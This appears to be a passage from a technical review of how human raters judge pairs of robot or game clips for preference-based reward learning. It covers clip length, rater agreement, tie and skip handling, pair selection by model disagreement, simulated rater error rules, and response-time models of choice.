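The total is lowest for clips of about 44 steps. With four times as much footage, the sampling error halves at every length and the best length rises to about 60 steps. Extra rater time is therefore best split between longer clips and more comparisons.

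The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the segment length that minimises this limit may not be the best in practice. Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated running robot, using segments of 5 to 40 steps in increments of 5. They tried six amounts of footage, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged over 4,000 training runs. The best length increased with the amount of footage, as the analysis predicts.

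A program generated all the synthetic answers in this experiment, far more than people could supply. It answered each question 50 times to estimate how strongly the rater preferred one segment. In the main experiments, each update used as much footage as 45 pairs of whole trajectories. If each trajectory has 1,000 steps, that footage yields 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments, which require 112,500 answers per update, and training took 100 updates. With 20-step segments, even the smallest amount of footage in the length experiment would require about 7,000 answers per update.

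Fixing the total footage approximates fixing human time better than fixing the number of answers does, but it omits the time a rater needs to make sense of each new scene, which Christiano and colleagues noticed with short clips. Short segments therefore take more rater time than the formula includes, so the best length for a human rater is longer than the formula predicts. The formula also uses the same maximum error $\nu$ at every length. A person who loses track of a long clip would make larger errors, which would favour shorter clips.

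### People judging video quality

Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) varied clip length in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* to find out whether tests of picture quality need the customary 10-second clips. Twenty-four postgraduate students watched pairs of videos, each made up of an original and a degraded copy. The researchers used four scenes, such as an aerial view of a house and a close-up of rippling water. They degraded each scene in five ways, by compressing it at four strengths or blurring it, and showed it for 1.5, 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds. Each student judged 100 pairs in a session of no more than 30 minutes.

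The two videos in a pair played one after the other, with a three-second grey screen in between. Viewers then wrote down which was worse and rated the quality of both on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". The study measured accuracy as the gap between the two ratings on a 100-point scale, not as the percentage of correct answers. A wider gap meant that viewers had noticed more of the damage.

With one student excluded as an outlier, accuracy rose roughly linearly from 1.5 to 7 seconds and dipped slightly at 10. It was significantly lower at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10 seconds (p-values between 0.024 and 0.036), but the three longest durations did not differ significantly from one another. Mercer Moss and colleagues stress that the differences were very small, and the linear trend across all five durations was not significant (p = 0.088).

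Longer viewing helped most when the damage was moderate. Duration had no significant effect with heavy compression or blurring, presumably because viewers could see the damage at once. The effect was weak with the lightest compression, and the researchers suggest that there was too little damage to notice even with extra time.

Much of the evidence comes from one scene, a shot of bottles and cans, which was the only one to show a significant effect when the researchers analysed the scenes separately. The camera in that shot stopped moving near the end, so viewers of the 10-second version also saw three seconds of still picture with readable text. The extra accuracy may have come from the easier picture rather than the extra time.

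When asked for the shortest clips they could judge with confidence, 12 viewers chose 5 seconds, 8 chose 3 seconds, 2 chose 7 and 1 chose 1.5. Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend 5-second clips for this type of test. If answering takes 5 seconds, a pair of 10-second clips takes 25 seconds and a pair of 5-second clips takes 15. Halving the clip length therefore saves only 40% of the time, because the answering time stays the same.

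Some of this probably applies to clips of robots and games. People need time to take in a moving scene, so the 1.5-second robot clips used in 2017 may be too short for subtle differences, even if they are long enough for obvious ones. Longer clips probably don't help when a pair is very easy to compare or nearly identical. Earlier work cited by Mercer Moss and colleagues suggests that long clips can also cause problems. Viewers of 30-second clips gave 10% more weight to the final 10 seconds, and in another study people rated the picture less critically when clips lasted a minute or more. If raters of behaviour also give more weight to the end of a clip, their answers will not fit a model that weighs every step equally.

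The levelling-off after 5 to 7 seconds is much less likely to carry over. Compression damage is present throughout a video, and Mercer Moss and colleagues deliberately chose scenes that changed little, so a longer clip mostly showed more of the same evidence. A longer clip of a robot may show something new. If the robot trips after four seconds, a three-second clip will not show the fall. The students also saw the same scene twice, while raters of behaviour often compare clips that start in different situations. Video-quality viewers watched each clip once and in sequence, whereas raters usually see two clips side by side and can often replay them.

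In an experiment on behaviour, the correct answer can change with clip length. A robot that is ahead after two seconds may have fallen by the sixth. If researchers computed the reference separately for each length, a difference in reference match could mean either that people judge one length better or that the pairs were easier to judge at that length. Researchers could keep the reference fixed by asking, at every length, which agent did better over the full six seconds, but raters of short clips would then have to guess what happened in the part they had not seen.

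### Choosing a length for one hour of rating

Choosing a clip length for human raters requires knowing how long each comparison takes, how often raters err or give no usable answer, and how much the reward model learns from a correct answer. The synthetic experiments address only the last of these. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a comparison takes 2 seconds plus 1 second for each second of clip. Suppose also that raters answer "can't tell" for 30% of 1.5-second pairs, 15% of 3-second pairs and 10% of longer ones. Of the remaining answers, 15% are wrong at 1.5 seconds, 10% at 3 seconds, 8% at 6 seconds and 12% at 12 seconds, where raters begin to lose track. The fifth column in the table gives the number of perfect answers equivalent to the usable ones, using the same information-theory calculation as before.

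| Clip length | Answers in an hour | Usable answers | Wrong | Equivalent perfect answers | Value if longer clips teach more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1,029 | 720 | 15% | 281 | 340 |
| 3 s | 720 | 612 | 10% | 325 | 560 |
| 6 s | 450 | 405 | 8% | 242 | 590 |
| 12 s | 257 | 231 | 12% | 109 | 380 |

If a correct answer is worth the same at every clip length, 3-second clips are best. In the last column, the value of a correct answer instead grows with the square root of clip length, so an answer about a 6-second clip is worth 1.41 times as much as one about a 3-second clip. On that assumption, 6-second clips are slightly better than 3-second clips. A test with the same number of error-free answers at each length would have favoured 12-second clips, which rank third here, far behind 3- and 6-second clips.

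If raters made errors on 10% of the 6-second clips instead of 8%, the value of those clips would fall to about 530 and the 3-second clips would win. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a difference between 8% and 10% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 3,200 usable answers at each length. At 5 and 8 seconds per comparison, that is more than eleven hours of rating, which is not worthwhile for a small job like this one, with only one hour of rating to plan. A short trial can still measure the time per comparison and the share of "can't tell" answers, which is enough to reject a length that is clearly too short.

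## Fifty raters on every pair

The last example used invented error rates because measured ones are rare. Most projects collect one answer per pair, so nobody can tell whether a second rater would have agreed. Katherine Metcalf and three colleagues at Apple collected fifty answers per pair for *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They compared the crowd's answers with those of an error-free synthetic rater while a simulated two-legged walker learned to stand, walk and run.

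### The walker and its raters

The walker practised each task for 500,000 steps. Raters gave feedback in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000. In each round the researchers drew pairs of clips at random, kept the 200 on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and showed each pair side by side to 50 raters.

Raters read a description of the task and chose left, right, equally good or "cannot tell". The researchers used the most common answer as the label and dropped any pair where that answer was "cannot tell". They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, chosen at random. They drew ten different sets of 100 to see how much the selection of pairs mattered.

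The 2,033 raters came from 46 countries and worked through an internal crowdsourcing platform that paid them per pair. They gave an average of 138 answers each, with totals ranging from 1 to 1,897. The platform did not let anyone judge the same pair twice, so the study has no data on self-consistency.

These averages imply about 280,000 answers. Metcalf and colleagues do not report how long an answer took. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the time Christiano and colleagues measured, the crowd would have spent 230 to 390 hours. At the same speed, one rater could have labelled 1,000 pairs for each of the three tasks in about 2.5 to 4 hours in total.

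### From poor to moderate agreement

Fleiss' kappa, calculated over all four answers and all three tasks, was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. If raters had used only "left" and "right" and every pair had produced the same split, a kappa of 0.1 would mean a vote of about 34 to 16, and 0.45 would mean 42 to 8. In practice, agreement varied widely between pairs. Even in the first round, about 30 of the 200 pairs formed a group with a kappa of 0.49 to 0.54, depending on the task.

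Low agreement in the first round is unsurprising. The walker had moved at random for 1,000 steps and then explored for 9,000 steps without any information about the tasks, so a typical pair showed two robots flailing. Raters judged the same 200 pairs for all three tasks.

In that round, the crowd's label matched the synthetic rater's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. With 173 usable pairs, the gap between standing and walking could easily be chance, but the lower figure for running probably isn't. Ties lower all three figures. The synthetic rater calls a tie only when two reward sums are exactly equal, which never happened, so every pair the crowd labelled a tie counted as a mismatch. If a fifth of the labels for running were ties, for example, the crowd would have agreed with the synthetic rater on about 73% of the rest.

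Random mistakes can't explain much of the mismatch here, because independent errors largely cancel out in a vote of 50. The crowd must have favoured a tie, or the other clip, on many of the same pairs. In Atari, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues partly blamed random mistakes for the weaker results of human labels.

Reference match dropped sharply in the second round for standing and running, and dropped less for walking. Over all of training, it was highest for walking and lowest for standing. In the last two rounds, it fell for walking and rose slightly for the other two tasks.

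### Ties and "can't tell"

"Cannot tell" won the vote on 27 of the 200 pairs (13.5%) in the first round, and on no more than that in any later round. The share of individual raters who felt unable to judge could have been higher or lower, because these figures count only the winning answer for each pair. For example, a pair stayed in the data if 15 people pressed "cannot tell" and 35 preferred the left clip.

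Ties were common throughout. To measure how strongly the crowd preferred one clip, Metcalf and colleagues compared the votes with an even split. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, their score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2-1}\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert u\rVert_2}-1\right)$$

where $x$ holds the shares of the vote for each side and $u$ is the even split (0.5, 0.5). A unanimous vote for one clip scores 1, and a vote of 40 to 10 scores 0.4. In the first round, most pairs scored below 0.4. The label for a tie scores 0 on this scale, so a low score can mean that raters agreed the clips were equal or that they disagreed about which was better.

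Metcalf and colleagues plotted the scores for each round but gave no percentages for ties. Ties became steadily rarer for standing as training went on. For walking and running, they became rarer at first and then more common, from step 90,000 according to one passage and from step 110,000 according to another. By the last round, ties and clear preferences were about equally common for those two tasks.

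### More agreement, weaker results

Raters agreed most in the final rounds, but walkers trained on their labels then fell behind. The table gives each walker's reward as a fraction of the reward earned by a walker trained on the true reward function, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Labels | Steps 0 to 190,000 | Steps 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.96 |
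| Walk | Human | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Synthetic | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people find it hard to tell good behaviours apart. As the walker improves, both clips in a pair come closer to the target, and the crowd can no longer guide the walker as well as a program that reads the exact reward. But they also remark that choosing seemed to get easier during training, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

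Standing had by far the largest gap, 0.61 against 0.96, and the lowest reference match. Yet raters agreed most on this task in the later rounds and called fewer ties as training went on. If the choice had become harder, agreement should have fallen and ties should have increased. The likelier explanation is that raters shared an idea of good standing that differed from what the reward function rewarded.

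Walking fits the explanation better. Ties were common at the end, reference match fell in the last two rounds, and the walker had become fairly good. The evidence for running is mixed, because ties were common but reference match rose slightly. Running also had the smallest gap, at 0.07.

Both remarks can be true, but of different pairs. Raters can easily compare a fall with steady walking, and such pairs would raise the average agreement even if two good walks were still hard to tell apart. Kappa combines all 200 pairs, so it cannot show how accurately people judge nearly identical clips.

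The timing of the gap suggests another cause. Human and synthetic labels produced almost the same results until raters gave their last answers at step 190,000. The walker then practised for another 310,000 steps with a fixed reward model. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on human labels generalised less well to behaviour it had not seen. A further round of rating at step 300,000 might have narrowed the gap, but they did not try one.

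The scoring also favours the synthetic labels, because the same reward function produced those labels and graded the walkers. A walker that did exactly what people wanted could still get a low grade. In one case, people's preferences and the reward function clearly diverged. The walker that people had trained to walk instead ran, with both feet off the ground at once, while the one they had trained to run may have been walking. Metcalf and colleagues did not ask raters which of the finished walkers they preferred.

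Training on the same late pairs with both kinds of label would separate these causes, but Metcalf and colleagues made that comparison only for the first round, where the crowd's labels did better. After 20,000 further steps, human labels gave 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for synthetic labels. The researchers attribute the crowd's advantage to ties. A synthetic rater has to pick a winner even when two flailing robots differ by a tiny amount of reward, and the reward model then learns to treat that difference as important.

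These early scores compare each walker with one that had trained for only 30,000 steps, so a score of 1.01 for running does not mean that the robot could run. Over the first 190,000 steps, the walker trained on human labels for running averaged only 0.40.

### Training only on pairs that raters agreed about

A project that collects several answers per pair could discard the pairs on which raters disagreed. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first round's answers. They ranked the pairs by the score defined above and trained one reward model on the top 100 and another on the bottom 100.

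| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within one standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, so agreement is some indication of how useful a pair is. But the pairs that everyone agrees about may be redundant, for instance if they all show that a robot lying on its back is not standing. Filtering also removes pairs that raters found equal, and those may be what made the crowd's labels useful in this round.

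However, the test was weak. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the top and bottom sets shared 27 pairs, and a random set would share about 58 with the top set. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so raters were quite divided on most of the "highest agreement" set. The test also covered only 20,000 steps of training and a single round, the one with the lowest agreement. Filtering might work better in later rounds, which have more pairs with a clear majority.

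Pairs with split votes could also be kept, with the vote shares used as training labels. A vote of 34 to 16 would become a label of 0.68 and 0.32, which would train the reward model to treat the preference as weak. Metcalf and colleagues used only the winning answer, so a vote of 34 to 16 counted as much as a unanimous one.

### Checking a crowd against experts

Fifty answers per pair is too expensive for most projects, so they usually check raters against a small set of expert answers instead. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) checked raters this way in *Uni-RLHF* for a public collection of labels covering 30 tasks, most with 2,000 pairs. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Clips lasted about 2 seconds for Atari games, 3.3 seconds for driving and robot hands, and 4 seconds for walking robots.

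Workers received written rules for each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For Atari games, the researchers also asked them to play for at least ten minutes. The researchers mixed pairs with known expert answers into the work and discarded labels from workers whose accuracy on those pairs fell below a threshold. Workers could answer "equal" but had no "can't tell" option.

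Yuan and colleagues tested these measures on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. They labelled 300 segments themselves and had crowd workers judge samples of 100 under three conditions. Accuracy was lowest when workers saw only the task description. It rose when they also saw the examples, and reached 98% when the researchers added the filter.

The 98% figure measures agreement with expert answers, and it is high partly because the filter removes labels that differ from the experts'. The task also left little to opinion, since the rules ranked reaching the finish and avoiding collisions first, followed by average speed, and allowed "equal" only if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The same procedure might produce a much lower figure for a question such as which robot walks more naturally. Yuan and colleagues do not report inter-rater agreement or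 the share of "equal" answers.

The researchers also compared agents trained on the crowd's labels with agents trained on synthetic ones. In driving, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, against 63% for those trained on synthetic labels. In Atari, the crowd-trained agents scored higher in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For walking and running robots, the result depended on the reward model. With one learning algorithm and a simple network as the reward model, agents averaged 51.9 points with crowd labels and 74.8 with synthetic labels. When the researchers replaced that network with a transformer, the scores were 71.8 with crowd labels and 63.3 with synthetic labels. An agent's final score is therefore an unreliable measure of how good the labels are.

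Other researchers have since reused this collection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative pairs for a rater to judge. On two of the tasks with crowd labels, the method did much worse than choosing pairs at random. The paper suggests that the labels may mix the preferences of several people, while the method assumes a single rater. Repeated answers to the same pairs would show whether that is right.

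### Five raters and a robot hand

Raters of subtle behaviour may decline to choose about half the time. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five people which of two simulated robot hands moved more like a human hand. The tasks included catching objects, opening doors and twisting off bottle caps. Raters watched whole trajectories side by side, because the tasks were short and the researchers thought cutting them would make judging harder. The raters made 1,000 comparisons in each of four iterations, and each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds.

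Raters could answer "left", "right" or "not sure". When they compared hands trained with the learned reward model against the original hands, they chose "not sure" in 52.7% of 500 comparisons after the first iteration and 50.9% after the last. On four tasks absent from the reward model's training data, they chose "not sure" 62.1% of the time. At 10 to 20 seconds per answer, each clear preference took roughly 20 to 50 seconds of rater time.

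The instructions explain part of this, because Ding and colleagues told raters to state a preference only when they were certain of a significant difference. Raters had to answer "not sure" both for ties and for pairs that were impossible to judge. The share of "not sure" answers also varied by task, ranging after the last iteration from 26% for removing a pen's cap to 71% for one of the catching tasks, though each figure rests on only about 30 answers. These rates are not comparable with the 13.5% in the walker study, which counts pairs that a crowd voted to drop and leaves out ties.

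Ding and colleagues could not calculate inter-rater agreement, because each rater saw a different random set of pairs. They did break down the answers by rater for two tasks, and most raters tended to choose the same sets of trained hands as looking more human.

### Newer data from 2026

Collecting a single answer per pair is still common. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics judge 6,000 pairs of clips of up to 5 seconds. The two clips in each pair played in sync, each showing a simulated robot copying the same human movement. Raters first checked whether either robot had fallen or failed to finish, then compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of movement and naturalness, in that order. They could also answer "similar" or "cannot compare". Liu and colleagues say that raters chose "similar" less often than a clear preference,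 but give no percentages. They list the lack of repeated answers as a limitation.

Their results still suggest, indirectly, that the raters were consistent. A reward model trained on these answers predicted 90.8% of the clear preferences in a separate test set, averaged over four types of movement. No model can predict random answers, so the raters must have applied fairly stable standards to those pairs. The figure leaves out the pairs that raters judged similar or impossible to compare, which were probably the hardest.

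Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people each judge 50 pairs on each of two robot-arm tasks, with no tie option. They report no agreement figure.

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people judge the same pairs of robot videos, some from a standard simulated benchmark and others from a simulation built to match a real robot. Raters had to choose one video, and the majority's choice became the label, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous vote.

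Wang and colleagues used these labels to test eight vision-language models (AI models that can interpret images and video). Each model described both videos and then chose between the descriptions. The models picked the same video as most raters on 78% to 87% of the benchmark pairs and on 88.5% to 93% of the pairs from the second setting. The robots' control programs differed more in skill in the second setting, which probably made those pairs easier to judge.

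## Pairs that look almost the same

When two clips are nearly identical, a rater may have to guess. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pairs lead to more mistakes. Pairs were grouped by the gap between the two clips' true total rewards, and people judged 60 pairs at each gap. Their answers matched the known reward function less often as the gap shrank.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 50 steps. The authors did the rating themselves and do not say how many of them took part. They plotted the match rates but did not publish the numbers. With 60 pairs, a match rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the plot can show a trend but not precise rates.

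The paper gives the raters' instructions for four tasks: a cheetah running, a two-legged walker running, a four-legged robot walking, and the same robot running. For the walker, raters had to prefer the upright robot, or the faster one if both or neither stood upright. These rules resemble the reward functions, so the raters knew much of what the program would score. People without such guidance would probably match the program's scores less often.

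*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which raters could skip unclear pairs. The reward gap within a pair was 10, 100 or 300 points for two robot-arm tasks, turning a dial and hammering a nail, and 1, 10 or 30 points for a walking robot. As the gap grew, raters skipped fewer pairs and their choices matched the reward more often. The authors again did the rating, with 60 pairs per gap.

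Some of the mismatches at small gaps may be real preferences rather than mistakes. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's total reward above its clip, to help them with doubtful pairs. In some comparisons most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

### Why disagreement selects hard pairs

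Rater time is limited, so many methods are designed to select only the most informative pairs. A common approach is to train several reward models on the same answers and then ask raters about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Metcalf and colleagues chose the pairs for their crowd this way. The approach tends to favour close pairs because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep when two segments have similar rewards and almost flat when one is far better.

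Suppose two reward models always differ by 1 in their estimates of the reward gap between two segments. If the true gap is 0, one model might estimate −0.5 and the other +0.5. Their predicted probabilities are 38% and 62%, 24 percentage points apart. If the true gap is 3, estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 give 92% and 97%, only 5 percentage points apart. The selection method would pick the first pair over the second, although the models' reward estimates differ equally on both.

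Mu and colleagues derive a general version. They assume that each model's estimate of a segment's reward varies around the true value with standard deviation $c$. For a true gap of $\Delta$, the variance of the predicted probability is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat P)\approx\mu(1-\mu)\Big(1-\frac1t\Big),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}},\qquad t=\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

The factor containing only $t$ is the same for every pair. The product $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest when $\mu$ is one half, which happens when the gap is zero. Ranking pairs by variance therefore puts those with gaps nearest zero at the top.

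The result assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every segment. In practice they may disagree more about unfamiliar behaviour, so a pair with a large gap can still rank highly if one robot does something new. Even so, disagreement tended to select close pairs in tests with synthetic raters. In *CLARIFY*, a synthetic rater skipped pairs whose rewards were too close. In the hammer task, it could answer only 13% of the pairs selected by disagreement, against 50% for a baseline that did not use disagreement. For the walking robot, the figures were 16% and 36%.

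Hard pairs can still be worth asking about if the answers are reliable. In tests on a four-legged robot, *B-Pref* found that selecting uncertain pairs produced better agents than random selection, even though the synthetic rater marked more of those pairs as ties. That rater never preferred the wrong segment, but a person guessing on the same pairs sometimes will, and the advantage may then disappear.

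### Choosing clearer pairs

S-EPOA, the method that Mu and colleagues propose, favours pairs that are both uncertain and different. The agent first practises a range of distinct behaviours, called skills, without any reward. A network then estimates how much reward each skill earns. For two segments produced by skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the selection score is

$$I=\big(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\big)\big(1+\text{Var}(\hat P)\big)$$

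where $R$ is the estimated reward and the method scales both the reward gap and the variance to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 2. A pair with half the maximum of each scores 2.25, so the method prefers it.

With a synthetic rater that could not tell close trajectories apart, the share of distinguishable pairs rose from 24% to 46% for the running walker, but only from 36% to 38% for the walking four-legged robot. Mu and colleagues also had people judge 60 pairs for each selection method. The raters' answers matched the reward more often on pairs from S-EPOA than on those from three other methods, though again the paper only plots the rates.

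CLARIFY learns from the pairs that raters skip. It places segments on a map, moving two segments apart if a rater could choose between them and closer together if the rater skipped the pair. When selecting new pairs, it favours those separated by distances at which raters could usually choose, then uses disagreement to pick among the remaining candidates.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with plain disagreement on the walking robot. People gave 100 answers in each of three runs per method.

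| Average over three runs | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which raters stated a preference | 63% | 53% |
| Preferences that matched the reward | 87% | 67% |
| Trained agent's score | 421 | 266 |

The difference in the number of stated preferences is not much larger than the spread between runs, but the difference in accuracy is much larger. Out of 100 pairs, CLARIFY would yield about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, while disagreement would yield 36 correct and 18 wrong. By the earlier information-theory calculation for noisy answers, CLARIFY's answers carry at most as much information as 28 perfect answers, and disagreement's at most as much as 4. The raters were again the authors, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which method had chosen each pair.

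That calculation leaves out whether an answer gives the reward model new information. Selecting only clear pairs may produce repeated questions about the same obvious differences. When Mu and colleagues selected only the distances most likely to give clear pairs, success with synthetic raters fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety.

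Researchers can also ask people how hard the choices are. In *CRED* (2026), a study of another selection method, participants compared robot routes drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene, with six pairs per task. They then rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choices were and completed a workload questionnaire. These ratings can show effort that a match rate doesn't measure, for instance when raters reach the right answer only after studying both routes closely.

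### B-Pref's rules for hesitation and error

*B-Pref* tests its five error rules one at a time, but *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies all five to every comparison in its noisy condition. The table gives Kim and Choi's settings for segments of $L$ = 25 steps, where $u_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\bar R$ is the average weighted sum over all recorded segments.

| Rule | What the program does |
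|---|---|
| Extra weight on recent steps | Scores each segment as $R=\sum_t 0.9^{L-t}u_t$ |
| Skip | Drops the pair if both scores are below $0.1\bar R$ |
| Tie | Gives a half-and-half label if the scores differ by less than $0.1\bar R$ |
| Random choice | Otherwise picks segment 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-12(R_1-R_2)})$ |
| Mistake | Reverses the choice with probability 0.1 |

Suppose $\bar R$ is 2 and neither score is low enough for a skip. The program then counts every pair with a gap below 0.2 as a tie. Just above 0.2, it picks the wrong segment 17% of the time. The error rate falls to 12% at a gap of 0.3 and stays close to 10% for gaps of 0.5 or more. The tie rule therefore removes most of the pairs that the random-choice rule would have gotten wrong.

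Human data support the general idea that raters make more errors on close pairs. The random-choice rule reproduces this pattern, but the mistake rule alone does not, because it makes errors equally likely on obvious and close pairs. The mistake rule's 10% rate is at the top of the 5% to 10% range that Ibarz and colleagues observed in Atari, and twice the 5% that Christiano and colleagues in effect assumed. It is far below the 33% mismatch rate on the walking-robot pairs selected by disagreement.

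A synthetic rater with a threshold for ties is also more realistic than one without. The crowd in the study by Metcalf and colleagues often called pairs equal, while the exact synthetic rater never did. But a fixed threshold makes every synthetic rater call the same pairs ties, whereas real raters often disagree about which pairs are tied.

The skip rule is harder to defend as a model of people. It drops a pair when both segments are poor, even if one is clearly worse. The raters in *CLARIFY* skipped pairs that they found unclear, so its synthetic rater uses a different rule, skipping a pair if

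$$|R_1-R_2|<\epsilon H\bar r$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are now unweighted sums, $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $\bar r$ is the average reward per step. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5, the segments must differ by at least half the reward of an average segment.

On the walking robot, this rule let the synthetic rater answer 16% of the pairs chosen by disagreement and 47% of those chosen by CLARIFY. People stated a preference on 53% and 63%, respectively. Some of their answers were probably guesses, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the rule is too strict. If each answer was either certain or a coin toss, the 67% accuracy on the disagreement pairs means that raters were certain of about a third of their answers, or 18% of all those pairs. The same calculation gives 47% for CLARIFY. Both estimates are close to the synthetic rater's figures, though with three runs per method this could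 be luck. On this reading, the rule roughly identifies the pairs that people can judge, and people often guess on the pairs that the synthetic rater skips.

Guessing matters because wrong answers do more harm than missing ones. In the *B-Pref* tests, agents learned fairly well from raters that skipped pairs or called ties. On the four-legged robot, these raters were more useful than one that always picked a winner. Agents often performed worse when raters made mistakes or chose at random.

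The rule about recent steps probably gives them too much weight at this setting. The last 10 of 25 steps get 70% of the total weight, compared with 40% if every step counted equally. As a rough comparison, the viewers of 30-second videos mentioned earlier gave only 10% more weight to the final third.

### Response time as a sign of difficulty

A rater who presses "left" after a long pause gives the same label as one who presses it at once, but the pause suggests a closer pair. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this relationship. It assumes that a rater gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two barriers, $+a$ for one clip or $-a$ for the other. After time $\tau$ the total is

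$$E(\tau)=v\tau+B(\tau)$$

where $B$ is random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The drift $v$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it is larger when one clip is clearly better. If a choice counts as +1 for the first clip and −1 for the second, then

$$\text{mean choice}=\tanh(av),\qquad \text{mean time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av),\qquad \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}}=\frac{v}{a}$$

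The probability of choosing the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-2av})$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of $2av$. The table shows the model's predictions for $a = 1$.

| Drift $v$ | Chooses the better clip | Mean choice | Mean time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

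A rater takes almost twice as long at a drift of 0.5 as at a drift of 2, and makes mistakes far more often. Dividing mean choice by mean time gives the exact drift in both cases.

Response times are most informative about clear pairs. As the drift rises from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, but the mean response time falls by 31%. As it rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the mean time falls by only 6%, while the share of correct choices rises by 11 points. A long response time can therefore show that a pair is close, but it is a poor measure of how close.

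Raters also differ in caution. At a drift of 0.5, a rater with a barrier of 2 would need 3.05 units of time, more than three times as long as a rater with a barrier of 1, and would be right in 88% of cases instead of 73%. A slow answer may therefore come from a careful rater rather than a hard pair.

With video, the measured time also includes watching the clips. If one unit in the table is a second and watching takes 3 seconds, the totals for drifts of 0.5 and 2 are 3.92 and 3.48 seconds. Dividing mean choice by these totals makes the second drift look about 2.4 times as large as the first, when it is four times as large. Subtracting a fixed viewing time would solve this unless raters replay the difficult pairs.

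### Learning preferences from response times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to another by dividing mean choice by mean response time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, none of which involved comparisons of agent behaviour, and simulated further answers from the fitted models. When total response time was fixed, using response times as well as choices identified the preferred option more reliably than using choices alone in all three datasets.

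In the same simulations, a method designed to select close pairs did worse than one that was not. Close pairs take longer to answer, so fewer fit into the time budget. Selecting pairs by disagreement therefore has a further drawback, which is missed when only the number of answers is counted. Li and colleagues also found that including the time people need to take in the options made little difference to the results. However, the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model by design, and Li and colleagues warn that response times from distracted crowd workers may be less reliable.

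Their estimator averages repeated answers to the same pair, which most projects do not collect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this requirement. They first make rough estimates of the reward gap, $r_0$, and of the mean response time, $t$. They then learn the final reward gap $r$ by minimising the average of

$$\big(Y-(T-t)\,r_0-r\,t\big)^2$$

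where $Y$ is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and $T$ is the measured time. If $t$ is accurate, the middle term averages zero and the best $r$ is mean choice divided by mean time, as in the model with $a$ = 1. The middle term also keeps small errors in the rough estimates from having much effect on the result. The method beat learning from choices alone on synthetic data and on a task with preferences between images. It has not had a test on trajectories.

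*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making. It also points out that researchers can often use time stamps to recover response times from experiments that were not designed to study them. The same could apply to old logs of clip comparisons, if the software recorded when each pair appeared.

Two studies concern language models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a certain type of model cannot always adapt to a new group of raters from their choices alone, but can if it also receives their response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to learn from raters with different preferences without knowing who gave which answer. According to that paper, the standard preference datasets for language models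 do not yet record response times.

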